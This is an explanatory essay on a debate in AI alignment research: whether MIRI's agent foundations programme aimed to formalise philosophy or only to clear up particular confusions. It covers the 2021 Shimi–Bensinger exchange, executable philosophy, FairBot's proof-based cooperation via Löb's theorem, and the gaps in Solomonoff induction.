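# Should AI alignment research try to formalise philosophy, or only resolve particular confusions?

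## What the disagreement is about and where it began

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers, or humanity at large, intend. Until about 2014, writers usually called the goal "Friendly AI". Some of the problem is ordinary engineering, but some looks more like philosophy, because anyone who wants a machine to decide well on other people's behalf needs an account of what a good decision is, what people value, and what the terms in the machine's model of the world refer to. Alignment researchers disagree about how to treat these questions. One group has wanted to formalise them, that is, to replace informal ideas with mathematical definitions from which people can prove theorems or write programs. Another group says that the aim was only ever to clear up particular confusions, and that a formula is one tool for doing so. Other researchers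 would rather build AI systems that reason well about philosophy and leave much of the work to them.

Most of the argument concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research organisation that says it addresses the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). In early 2021, MIRI still introduced itself on its homepage with the phrase "foundational mathematical research", while most people working on alignment were running experiments on neural networks.

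### The exchange of August 2021

The most direct debate between the two positions took place in a comment thread on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (Adam Shimi, 30 August 2021) proposed dividing the field into conceptual research, which covers the ideas and problem statements of alignment, and applied research, which tests those ideas in experiments and adapts existing methods such as deep learning.

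A reader had told Shimi that this resembled MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a short essay from November 2013 in which Luke Muehlhauser described Friendly AI research as moving from philosophical ideas to mathematics and then to working software. Shimi added an appendix explaining why he thought the comparison was wrong. He wrote that the vast majority of the field no longer saw "any hope of formalizing all of philosophy and then just implementing that". He also complained that the essay left applied researchers with little to do except implement formal models exactly, and argued that informal clarification often helps far more than formal work.

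Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments on Shimi's post. He could not find the claim about all of philosophy in Muehlhauser's essay, and he did not see what such a project would have to do with Friendly AI. He read Muehlhauser as claiming only that the research starts from fuzzy puzzles of the kind philosophers debate and then tries to treat them more formally.

Shimi admitted that his wording was hyperbole but maintained his criticism of "old-school MIRI". His impression was that its researchers believed solving alignment required clearing up "every related philosophical problem" in mathematical form and then turning the mathematics into a working system. This claim is weaker than the one in the appendix because it covers only the philosophical problems that bear on alignment. But Shimi kept the word "every", the requirement that answers be mathematical, and the step straight from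 mathematics to implementation. He said few people still held this view because of doubts about whether it was feasible, whether there was time for it, and whether it would apply to neural networks.

Bensinger pointed out that Shimi's account was ambiguous. Shimi had spoken of an impression, which suggests a misunderstanding, and then of a view that others had rejected, which suggests that MIRI once held it. Bensinger denied that MIRI had held it, writing that the work "has always been about deconfusion", but agreed that MIRI had done a terrible job of explaining this. He said the researchers had tried to sketch how to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability), had immediately run into problems about self-reference and counterfactuals, and had wanted to solve these quickly so that they could return to the sketch. He quoted his colleague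 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who recalled thinking that a textbook from 200 years in the future would need one line to explain how to get past such an obstacle.

Shimi answered that he had mentally summarised this process as needing to solve a lot of philosophical issues before anything worked. He added that the research had always seemed to him to aim more at a perfectly rational AGI than at an aligned one. Bensinger replied that perfect rationality would be an odd goal, because it is unattainable and would not be enough for good outcomes anyway. He said that the methods that eventually help with alignment will not look like decision theory, but that researchers who are confused about something as basic as decision theory are probably in no position to find those methods efficiently, just as somebody who does not know whether chess is computable is badly placed to look for good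 chess programs.

Part of Shimi's complaint was that MIRI's work had led him, and people he later mentored, to believe they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment at all. This complaint can be fair even if Bensinger is right about what the researchers intended, and Bensinger partly concedes it by acknowledging poor communication.

### What agent foundations studied

The disagreement is about MIRI's agent foundations programme, which studies the theory of how idealised agents reason and make decisions. Shimi and Bensinger used an older label, "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), for much the same research. Issawiki's *Agent foundations* notes, however, that HRAD was originally one part of a wider agenda that also included value specification and designs that tolerate human error.

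Three of its topics come up repeatedly. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) framed decision theory as the study of how to identify the best action available to an agent, given a description of the agent, its environment and some set of preferences. Logical uncertainty arises when a reasoner has the relevant facts but lacks the time or computing power to work out what follows from them, like a person who has the complete plans of an elaborate machine but still cannot tell where a ball will come out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, so they must model something larger than themselves and treat themselves as one more physical system.

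In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's Nate Soares (2018) defined "deconfusion" as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation has only tangled thoughts about it, and Soares said the same was true of the best mathematicians of 1700. Students who have learned the concepts of later mathematicians avoid this confusion. A formal theory removed the confusion in this example, but Soares's definition does not require one.

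The main dates are these:

- November 2013: Muehlhauser publishes his essay on philosophy, mathematics and engineering.
- 23 December 2014: MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduces the agenda by Soares and Benya Fallenstein, at first under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In 2016 MIRI announces a new title with the words "Agent Foundations", to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning.
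- 2017: MIRI begins a separate line of research that involves writing experimental software.
- 22 November 2018: Soares publishes the update that defines deconfusion.
- December 2020: Soares writes that the research push of 2017 has "largely failed", a judgement that MIRI repeated in its strategy update of 2024. Agent foundations continues with smaller-scale support.
- 30 August 2021: Shimi publishes his post, and the exchange with Bensinger follows.
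- June 2024: MIRI (2024) announces that the agent foundations team will leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had become increasingly pessimistic about significant results arriving in time.

Soares's long explanation of deconfusion came almost four years after the agenda, so a sceptic could doubt Bensinger's word "always" and suspect that MIRI had redescribed its aims after the fact. The earlier texts are a better guide to what the researchers thought when they began.

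### Three ambitions

It helps to separate three ambitions before going to those texts, since evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Someone might want to formalise all of philosophy, whether or not an AI needs it. A more limited aim is to formalise every philosophical problem on which an aligned AI depends. A researcher with this aim can ignore the philosophy of art but not decision theory or the nature of human values, and cannot finish a design until they have formalised every problem the AI depends on. The most modest aim is to formalise a concept only where doing so removes a confusion. A researcher with this aim may drop a formalism once it has made the problem clear, and may never put it into a program. Shimi's appendix was about formalising all of philosophy, and his revised charge was about formalising everything alignment depends on. Bensinger replied that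 MIRI only wanted to remove the confusions.

There is no good evidence that anyone at MIRI wanted to formalise all of philosophy. Muehlhauser's claim covered the sub-problems of Friendly AI. Soares and Fallenstein mostly set aside the ethical question of whose wishes a superintelligent system should serve, and they classed uncertainty about moral claims as a problem still largely in the realm of philosophy. Not all of the researchers believed that philosophy had a single formula to find, either. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, quote a 2018 remark by Abram Demski of MIRI: "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". Demski explained that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about the things people use words like "rationality" and "agency" to describe.

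The ambition to formalise everything alignment depends on is harder to dismiss. Muehlhauser placed "each sub-problem" of Friendly AI on a spectrum that ends in engineering, and he warned that philosophical mistakes could be fatal once humanity builds a self-improving AI. MIRI's *Our New Technical Research Agenda Overview* listed three challenges that people must meet, one of which was how to specify beneficial goals formally. It also called a solid theoretical understanding "necessary" for confidence that a system is aligned. In the version under the later title, Soares and Fallenstein called it "important" and changed "theoretical" to "formal", which made the demand weaker but more mathematical. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* could also have given an outsider Shimi's impression, since it stated that for safety purposes the organisation preferred "a mathematical equation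 defining general intelligence" to "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge".

Yet several passages in the agenda do not fit his charge. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that researchers need not solve every part of the problem in advance, because people could delegate some of the work to early smarter-than-human systems if they had enough reason to trust the results. They also considered it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the full intentions of a system's operators in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, and concluded that the system would have to learn them.

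Their account of formal understanding also separates the mathematics from the program. They said such an understanding requires a precise statement of the problem a system is meant to solve and a precise explanation of why that system should solve it. Only the first could be studied in 2014, because nobody had a smarter-than-human system to explain. Their example was Claude Shannon's idealised solution to chess from 1950, which searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks from the outcomes. No computer can build the full tree, so the solution is useless as a program, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical shortcut should approximate and has some reason to trust the shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein expected a theory of good decisions to help in the same way, even if it proved "too idealized to be directly implemented", which is quite different from formalising the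 philosophy and then implementing the formula.

They had also anticipated Shimi's suspicion that the work was more about rationality than alignment, noting that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like generic AI theory. They accepted that progress on these topics might make intelligent systems in general easier to design, but argued that it would make aligned systems in particular much easier to design.

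Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher with no interest in defending its programme, wrote about it in a September 2024 post, *Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview*. (Executable philosophy is Yudkowsky's term for philosophy whose concepts are precise enough for writing programs.) She says that she and other MIRI researchers regarded their problems as philosophical, and as more relevant and better defined than the usual questions of academic philosophy. These problems included decision theory, logical uncertainty and ontology identification, the problem of locating the things a goal refers to inside a machine's model of the world. According to Taylor, the researchers clearly thought they would have to solve many such problems to build Friendly AI, and she finds it hard to imagine how anyone could build it without solving much of philosophy. She does not claim that MIRI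 set out to solve philosophy for its own sake, and she doubts that anyone there used such a slogan.

Neither account is neutral, since Bensinger was speaking for his own organisation about work that had begun years earlier, and Taylor considers the project a failure. But the accounts are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Both say that the researchers meant to deal with philosophical problems that stood between them and an aligned AI. They differ about how large those problems were. Bensinger remembers a handful of irritating obstacles that looked as if they should be resolved quickly, whereas Taylor has in mind how much philosophy an aligned AI would have required. They may both be right, if the researchers expected short answers to problems that turned out to be deep.

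The charge that Shimi kept is partly correct. In 2014 MIRI held that certain theoretical insights had to come before anyone built a smarter-than-human system, and it looked for those insights in mathematics. The documents do not support the word "every" in the charge, and they count against the idea that programmers would then simply implement the result. By 2018 Soares had made the modest ambition explicit. He wrote that the research was meant to give future developers a clear view of the problem, not to provide solutions that directly showed how to build a well-aligned AGI.

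### Four arguments for the same research

Insiders were also uncertain about MIRI's aims. Rice and Manheim reviewed the published papers and forum discussions and consulted people who had taken positions. They found that advocates of HRAD had sometimes used more than one argument or left unclear which one they were making. They distinguished four arguments, which they called incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction, and treated the last two as special cases of deconfusion.

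Their distinctions depend on what they mean by a precise theory. A precise theory resembles those of physics, in that people can build two or more levels of abstraction on top of it. An imprecise theory, like a good analogy, is useful and even predictive where it applies, but it supports at most one further level.

| Case | What its advocates claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | HRAD research has some value for alignment, with no claim that it is better than other research | The research improves understanding of some topic relevant to safety |
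| Deconfusion | There is no hope of aligning advanced AI while researchers remain this confused about agency | Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps people to align an AGI |
| Precise specification | Researchers need a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Such a theory exists for them to find, and they can use it to help align an AGI |
| Prediction | Researchers need a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | They can find a theory that covers arbitrary agents, including opaque ones |

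Prediction demands far more of a theory than precise specification does. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system x will act". Precise specification requires a theory under which P(x) is true of at least one system (∃x P(x)), which the researchers may choose and design to be intelligible. Prediction requires a theory under which P(x) is true of every advanced AI system (∀x P(x)), whatever methods other people used to build it.

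Deconfusion, precise specification and prediction are all arguments for putting HRAD before other safety research. They therefore also require that the safety of advanced AI matters and that the main alternative, making machine-learning systems safe, is unlikely to succeed. Rice and Manheim leave incidental utility out of this scheme because a person can find decision theory useful for understanding how AI systems might fail, as the researcher Wei Dai does, without ranking it above other research.

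When Rice and Manheim matched the arguments to people, they listed Yudkowsky, Bensinger, Demski and Soares, all of MIRI, under deconfusion. For precise specification they could cite only Demski, who expected that people would at some point be able to build agents from the ground up but did not necessarily claim to be working towards it. They found nobody at MIRI who made the prediction case, though John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, did. Some critics, including Daniel Dewey of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, seemed to attribute that case to MIRI. So Shimi was not the first critic to attribute to MIRI a more demanding programme than its staff defended.

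This partly supports Bensinger. The statements that Rice and Manheim quote in support of deconfusion date from 2016 to 2018, after the agenda, and Bensinger commented on a draft of their paper. The one much older statement they cite suggests a larger ambition. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that building an AGI would take enough mastery of rationality to make a working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands. He was discussing AI in general, not its safety, but the sentence describes the kind of theory that precise specification requires.

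The deconfusion case requires the least from the theory, but its advocates have to explain how clearer thinking among researchers leads to a safer machine. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that this takes too many steps, each resting on an assumption, and that researchers cannot get through them with an imprecise theory. Richard Ngo objects that people who work on the safety of machine learning also become less confused as they go, so agent foundations may not be the best route even to deconfusion. Shah and Paul Christiano question the case for precise specification because they doubt that good reasoning has an exact theory at all, and Dewey questions it because he doubts that such a theory would be usable in a practical system.

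Shimi accepts much of the case for deconfusion. He wrote in his appendix that deconfusion is what matters, and he regarded mathematical models as tools for clarifying an intuition. He disagrees with Bensinger about the condition on machine learning. Shimi thought that AGI might well be "prosaic", meaning built with methods like today's, and that if so, the important task was aligning neural networks. Bensinger thought that aligning prosaic AGI and writing down a perfectly aligned AGI from scratch were both "super doomed", and he put his hope in approaches that did neither.

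## The case for turning philosophy into mathematics and programs

The argument for formalising the philosophy behind AI begins with the fact that developers can't make a computer choose well until they define "good decision" as something it can calculate. If they skip this step, the machine will still act on whatever rule or measure they happened to give it. Anyone who builds an advanced AI therefore answers some philosophical questions, whether or not they mean to.

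In his essay of November 2013 for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser compared this work to the history of causality, which philosophers debated for centuries before Judea Pearl and others gave it a mathematical theory and engineers turned the theory into software. He thought that each sub-problem of Friendly AI sat somewhere on the same path. At the philosophical end he put some loose wishes about what the AI should be like. It should be benevolent and powerful enough to eliminate suffering, it should leave room for moral progress instead of fixing today's values in place, and it should stay beneficent while it rewrites its own core algorithms. A programmer could not write a line of code from any of these. A few pieces had moved further along:

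| Topic | Mathematics by late 2013 | Software by late 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes from data | Pearl's causal models | Programs that run on ordinary computers |
| Learning from observation | Solomonoff induction | Approximations for very limited uses |
| Remaining stable through self-modification | Toy versions of two pieces of the problem | None mentioned |
| Cooperation between similar reasoners ("superrationality") | Apparently done for the most part | A little |

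Muehlhauser wrote that researchers had produced the toy versions to gain insight through formal analysis, and that the researchers did not claim to have solved those pieces of the philosophical problem.

Muehlhauser had two reasons for urgency. Mistakes could be fatal, since people may have no chance to correct a self-improving AGI afterwards. The work also has a time limit, which he described using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline". He cited the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who had warned that technology was rapidly leaving philosophy behind. The builders of the first self-improving AI will have to use whatever answers are available at the time, whereas academics can leave a question open for another hundred years.

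This explains the hurry, but not why the work should be done in mathematics rather than careful prose. Muehlhauser wanted mathematics because people are already fairly good at turning it into working machines, so a problem in mathematical form is much closer to a solution. Mathematics also makes an idea easier to criticise. Someone who writes an intuition down as a definition often discovers that it is incoherent, and other people can then find consequences that its author missed. Sometimes they find that the definition left out what mattered, and everyone has to return to the informal question with a better idea of what to ask.

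### Executable philosophy

Yudkowsky's wiki page *Executable philosophy* (last revised in June 2016) describes a method for doing this work. He uses "executable" in two senses. In the computing sense, the terms of a philosophical analysis must help somebody write a program. In the business sense of executing a plan well, the method must produce adequate answers within years or decades, because centuries would be too late.

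Yudkowsky's most contentious rule is to treat some disputed claims as settled, because of the need for speed. He assumes that the universe is a single, mathematically simple causal process with nothing non-natural in it, and that human thought is computable. He considers the unity of physics better established than any philosophical argument against it. He therefore thinks researchers should ask which reduction of a thing to simpler parts is correct, rather than whether to reduce it at all. He adds that most naturalistic theories will still be wrong, so accepting the premise does not justify adopting the first naturalistic theory proposed.

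Yudkowsky recommends approaching a confusing question by asking what process in the mind produces the confusion. Philosophers usually ask whether free will is compatible with determinism. That question may have no answer, because people may not mean anything coherent by "free will". But people's brains are certainly running some algorithm that makes them feel that they have free will and that determinism threatens it, so a question about that algorithm does have an answer. He does not consider it enough to say that humans evolved a sense of free will because it was socially useful, since this explains why the feeling arose but not how it works. The inquiry continues until the issue no longer feels confusing, even if some position sounds persuasive much earlier. To check their understanding, researchers can ask whether they could write the code for an AI that would be confused in the same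 way they were.

Yudkowsky treats ethics similarly. He asks what algorithm would compute goodness, where a philosopher might ask what goodness is made of. He requires every concept in the description to be computable too, so anyone who defines "good" in terms of "better" must also have a way to compute "better". He compares this to chess, where someone could write twenty pages analysing the goodness of a move in terms of which moves are better than others and be no closer to a program that plays chess. The opposite mistake, which he calls greedy reductionism, is to treat one easily computed feature, such as control of the centre, as the whole of good chess. He says that good programmers learn to avoid this.

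The method is attractive because it helps researchers notice when they have not made progress. But it also changes the question, possibly to an easier one. If neuroscientists found the exact algorithm behind people's feelings about free will, this would probably end some disputes, but a judge might still wonder whether to punish someone who could not have acted otherwise. Likewise, a complete description of how people form moral judgements would not show whether an AI should copy those judgements or correct them. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this when he says that asking how to design an AGI that computes goodness puts the problem of goodness in a practical setting without solving it.

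### The quarrel with academic philosophy

Yudkowsky thinks that AI researchers cannot simply adopt the results of academic philosophy. He complains that philosophers benefit from arguing about remote possibilities, because an open dispute keeps generating publications. He believes this has damaged metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. According to him, most metaethical theories deal with non-natural or irreducible properties, and the few naturalists have to keep defending naturalism instead of building on it. He also says that many academic philosophers have never learned the programmer's habit of checking whether a concept would compile.

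The complaint about metaethics is partly testable. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.64% of the 1,024 who answered the question about morality accepted or leaned towards naturalist realism, the view that moral facts exist and are part of the natural world, compared with 26.56% for non-naturalism. Most of the others chose constructivism, expressivism or error theory, which do not usually involve non-natural properties. So naturalists are not a small minority among philosophers, though Yudkowsky was describing published theories, which the survey did not count. He is right that the field has not settled the matter, since no position attracted a third of respondents. About 22% of those who answered a question on consciousness leaned towards dualism, which is hard to reconcile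 with a premise that Yudkowsky asks his readers to assume.

The philosopher Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, replied to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, but his objections also apply to executable philosophy. He agreed that moral reasoning is a kind of applied logic, but denied that it is logic "all the way down", as Yudkowsky had put it, because logic needs axioms to start from. Pigliucci argued that the axioms of ethics come from the biology of conscious social animals with particular needs, and that Yudkowsky had simply assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips.

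Pigliucci also objected to the talk of algorithms. He noted that no computer program can produce all and only the truths of number theory, so algorithms have limits even in mathematics, and ethics is unlikely to be easier. One reader replied that any procedure for getting from facts about the world to moral evaluations counts as an algorithm. Pigliucci answered that using the word this broadly merely amounts to asking people to be clear about what they mean, and adds "a patina of pseudo-rigor".

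The point about number theory rules out a program that settles every question, but an AI choosing between two actions only needs some procedure for choosing, and it will have one regardless of what philosophers think of algorithms. His argument about axioms is a stronger objection. If morality depends on contingent facts about human beings, then nobody can derive it by logic, and any formal definition has to get those facts from somewhere. A defender of formalisation can accept this and say that the AI should learn them, which is roughly what Soares and Fallenstein concluded about the intentions of a system's operators. The mathematics would then describe how to learn values, and much of the content of those values would come from people.

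Other academics think the gulf is smaller than Yudkowsky suggests. For *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) interviewed Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher who had read LessWrong as a graduate student. Livengood said that academics could recognise its theses as reasonable philosophy. He had heard people describe Carnegie Mellon University's philosophy department as the result of treating philosophy as a kind of engineering, which he considered a good thing. He also praised Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell whose approach is close to what Yudkowsky asks for. Halpern takes puzzles that philosophers have collected about knowledge and causation, writes a formal definition, and adjusts it to the problem he wants to solve.

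David Chalmers, whom Reason quotes, thought it healthy for people on LessWrong to mostly ignore professional philosophy. But when he tried to interest academic decision theorists in the new decision theories developed there, he found that the lack of a really clear statement of the ideas got in the way.

### Superrationality as a worked example

Among the pieces of philosophy that Muehlhauser said had mostly become mathematics, superrationality shows best what formalising an idea involves. The idea comes from a magazine column of June 1983 that Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted. It concerns a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect:

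| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $3 each | You get $0, the other gets $5 |
| **You defect** | You get $5, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

The usual analysis is that you should defect. Defecting gets you $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if they defect. Two players who both follow this advice get $1 each, although they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

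Hofstadter thought ideal reasoners would do better. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the right move, any two ideal reasoners in the same position will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different towns will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Neither player can then exploit the other, which leaves only mutual cooperation at $3 and mutual defection at $1, so each reasoner should cooperate. Their choices match because both follow from the same argument, not because one causes the other. He called reasoners "superrational" if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on.

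Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends, each of whom had to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect against all nineteen others. They would have earned $57 each if all had cooperated and $19 each if all had defected. Hofstadter hoped everyone would cooperate and expected a majority to, but fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators also disappointed him, including one who said he did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

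Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality and explained his intuition mainly through examples. Hofstadter's column leaves open how similar two reasoners must be before one can treat the other's choice as a copy of its own, and his twenty friends disagreed even though all of them were bright.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues presented a version of the game, developed at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, in which a related question has an exact answer. The players are computer programs, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. The economist Ken Binmore had considered such a setting in the 1980s, and other academics had already found a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. This program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if and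 only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. It is brittle, because two CliqueBots written slightly differently will defect against each other.

A natural improvement is to run the opponent's program and see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this regress with a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express claims about what a program will do and what is provable.

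FairBot is "unexploitable", meaning that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that both would defect.

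□φ means "φ is provable in Peano Arithmetic". Löb's theorem is that if □φ → φ is provable in Peano Arithmetic, then so is φ. This is surprising, but the proof is short. There is a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If ψ is provable, then so is "if ψ is provable, then φ", and so is the fact that ψ is provable. Together these make φ provable, and φ then follows from □φ → φ. This argument proves "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ is provable, and therefore so is φ.

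Now take two FairBots, written by different people. Let A stand for "the first cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first". The proof of cooperation goes as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and the first cooperates if it finds a proof of B. Anyone can read this off their code, so Peano Arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. If both A and B are provable, then both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
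3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, A ∧ B is provable. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument does not require the two programs to have the same code. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate with each other, and so will some that search for proofs in different formal systems.

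FairBots cooperate because the programmer made cooperation the move that requires a proof, not because Löb's theorem favours cooperation as such. Suppose instead that a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same five steps, two copies of this program will defect against each other.

FairBot also has a flaw. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns $3 when it could safely have earned $5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a serious fault, since many things in the world behave like CooperateBot and nobody feels obliged to repay them. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker. Their program PrudentBot adds a second condition: it cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.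 Checking this condition requires slightly stronger axioms than Peano Arithmetic. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector means ruling out a false proof that the defector cooperates, which requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

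The mathematics also shows that no program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. This would have been hard to guess from Hofstadter's column. Barasz and colleagues tried weaker definitions of the best program within their framework and found further obstacles, but did not prove that a useful definition is impossible.

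The theorem's account of superrationality assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and sound axioms, and its basic form allows an unlimited search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues say that a program with a limit on the length of proofs will behave the same way if the limit is high enough, but they admit that even the finite versions might need intractably long computations. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) took up the case of agents with limited resources. Barasz and colleagues also say that their results have no direct implications for people, whose ability to read each other is sometimes impressive but bears little resemblance to this artificial setup. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

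The larger omission is Hofstadter's central claim that his friends could cooperate just by knowing that the others were rational too, without inspecting each other's minds or even talking. Barasz and colleagues call this claim controversial and replace it with the stronger assumption that each player can predict the other from its code. Hofstadter cooperated because he compared $3 with $1 and chose the better world. FairBot's code contains no payoffs, so the person who decides which program to submit has to make that comparison. That person has a good reason to choose FairBot against another FairBot, because the other program cooperates only with a program that cooperates back, so nobody can get more than $3 from it.

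But the formal version also covers cases that Hofstadter's argument does not. His reasoning depends on symmetry between the players, while FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate despite following different rules. Muehlhauser's claim that superrationality "seems" to have become mathematics "for the most part" was fair for cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, but it overstated how well the mathematics captures what Hofstadter had asked of his friends.

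### Solomonoff induction and what it left out

Muehlhauser chose the word "seems" deliberately. He thought people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into machines. His example was Solomonoff induction, which some very sophisticated thinkers had called a perfect theory of induction. He said it falls short for relatively subtle reasons, and left the explanation to later work by Yudkowsky.

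Induction is predicting the future from the past. Many patterns can fit the same observations, and philosophers have long struggled to say which of them a person should expect to continue. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general answer in the 1960s. He represented all observations so far as a string of zeros and ones, x, and treated every program that could generate such a string as a hypothesis about the world. A program n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of x, written M(x), is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit will be 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

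Suppose the string so far is 010101. A very short program prints "01" forever, and a longer one prints "01" three times and then only zeros. Both fit the data, but if the second program is ten bits longer, it gets about a thousandth of the first one's weight, so the predictor assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing. This weighting quantifies scientists' preference for simple theories, and the predictor discards any program that makes a wrong prediction.

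This looked like a complete theory of induction because of what Solomonoff and others proved about it. The predictor covers every computable pattern, so its user does not have to guess in advance what kind of world they live in. If the process that generates the observations has a program of k bits, then M gives any string at least about 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the true process gives it. The predictor's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the true process from the start by only about k bits, however long the observations go on. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor loses at most about 1,000 extra bits in total, so it eventually predicts almost as well as the true process itself.

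It was obvious from the beginning that nobody could compute M exactly. Doing so would require knowing which programs eventually print x and which run forever without printing it, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this in general. On its own, this would make Solomonoff induction an ideal to approximate, like Shannon's solution to chess.

MIRI's researchers were more worried about a gap in the ideal itself. Soares and Fallenstein argued in the 2014 agenda that Solomonoff had described a reasoner separate from the world it observes, whereas a real AI is part of its world. Demski and Garrabrant later made this a central theme of *Embedded Agency*. The guarantee about k bits applies only if the true process is among the predictor's hypotheses, all of which are computable. The predictor itself is not computable, so a world that contains it is not computable either, and the guarantee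 does not apply to that world.

Suppose a world contains a Solomonoff predictor and a machine that reads the predictor's forecast for the next bit, then outputs whichever bit the predictor considered less likely. The predictor will always be wrong. Replacing it with a computable approximation does not help, because someone can build the same machine around the approximation. The problem can also arise in a world that is not hostile, because markets and other people respond to predictions, and an AI may have to make predictions about its own hardware.

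Predictions can also behave strangely when the truth is missing from the list of hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one third of the time or that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. As the lead shifts between heads and tails, the reasoner will swing forever between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

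The theory of Solomonoff prediction also doesn't explain how to give an AI goals about the outside world. A Solomonoff predictor forecasts its sensor readings, and its best hypothesis is a program. Nothing in the theory identifies which parts of that program correspond to people or anything else an AI should care about. Anyone who wants to give the system such a goal has to solve this problem separately.

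Solomonoff's theorems are correct. The loss occurred earlier, when the informal problem of learning about the world became the formal problem of predicting a string from outside it. A critic of formalisation can point out that the precision of the result helped to hide the omission. Its defenders can reply that the precision also made the omission possible to find, because nobody could have said that the reasoner was missing from its own hypotheses until someone had specified them.

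The practical difficulty for Muehlhauser's programme is that no theorem can prove that a definition captures the informal idea behind it. Yudkowsky advises checking for any lingering sense that something is unresolved, and asking whether one has "merely chopped off all the interesting parts of the problem". That test depends on the judgement of the person applying it, and some very capable people apparently judged Solomonoff induction to be complete.

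## Proposals to write a complete goal for an AI in mathematics

A few researchers have tried to write down in mathematics everything that an advanced AI should aim for. The result would be a formal goal, a complete expression that leads to good outcomes when an AI maximises it, however powerful the AI becomes. These researchers describe a procedure that would work out what people value, rather than listing those values themselves, and the AI's goal is whatever the procedure would produce. Bostrom calls this strategy "indirect normativity".

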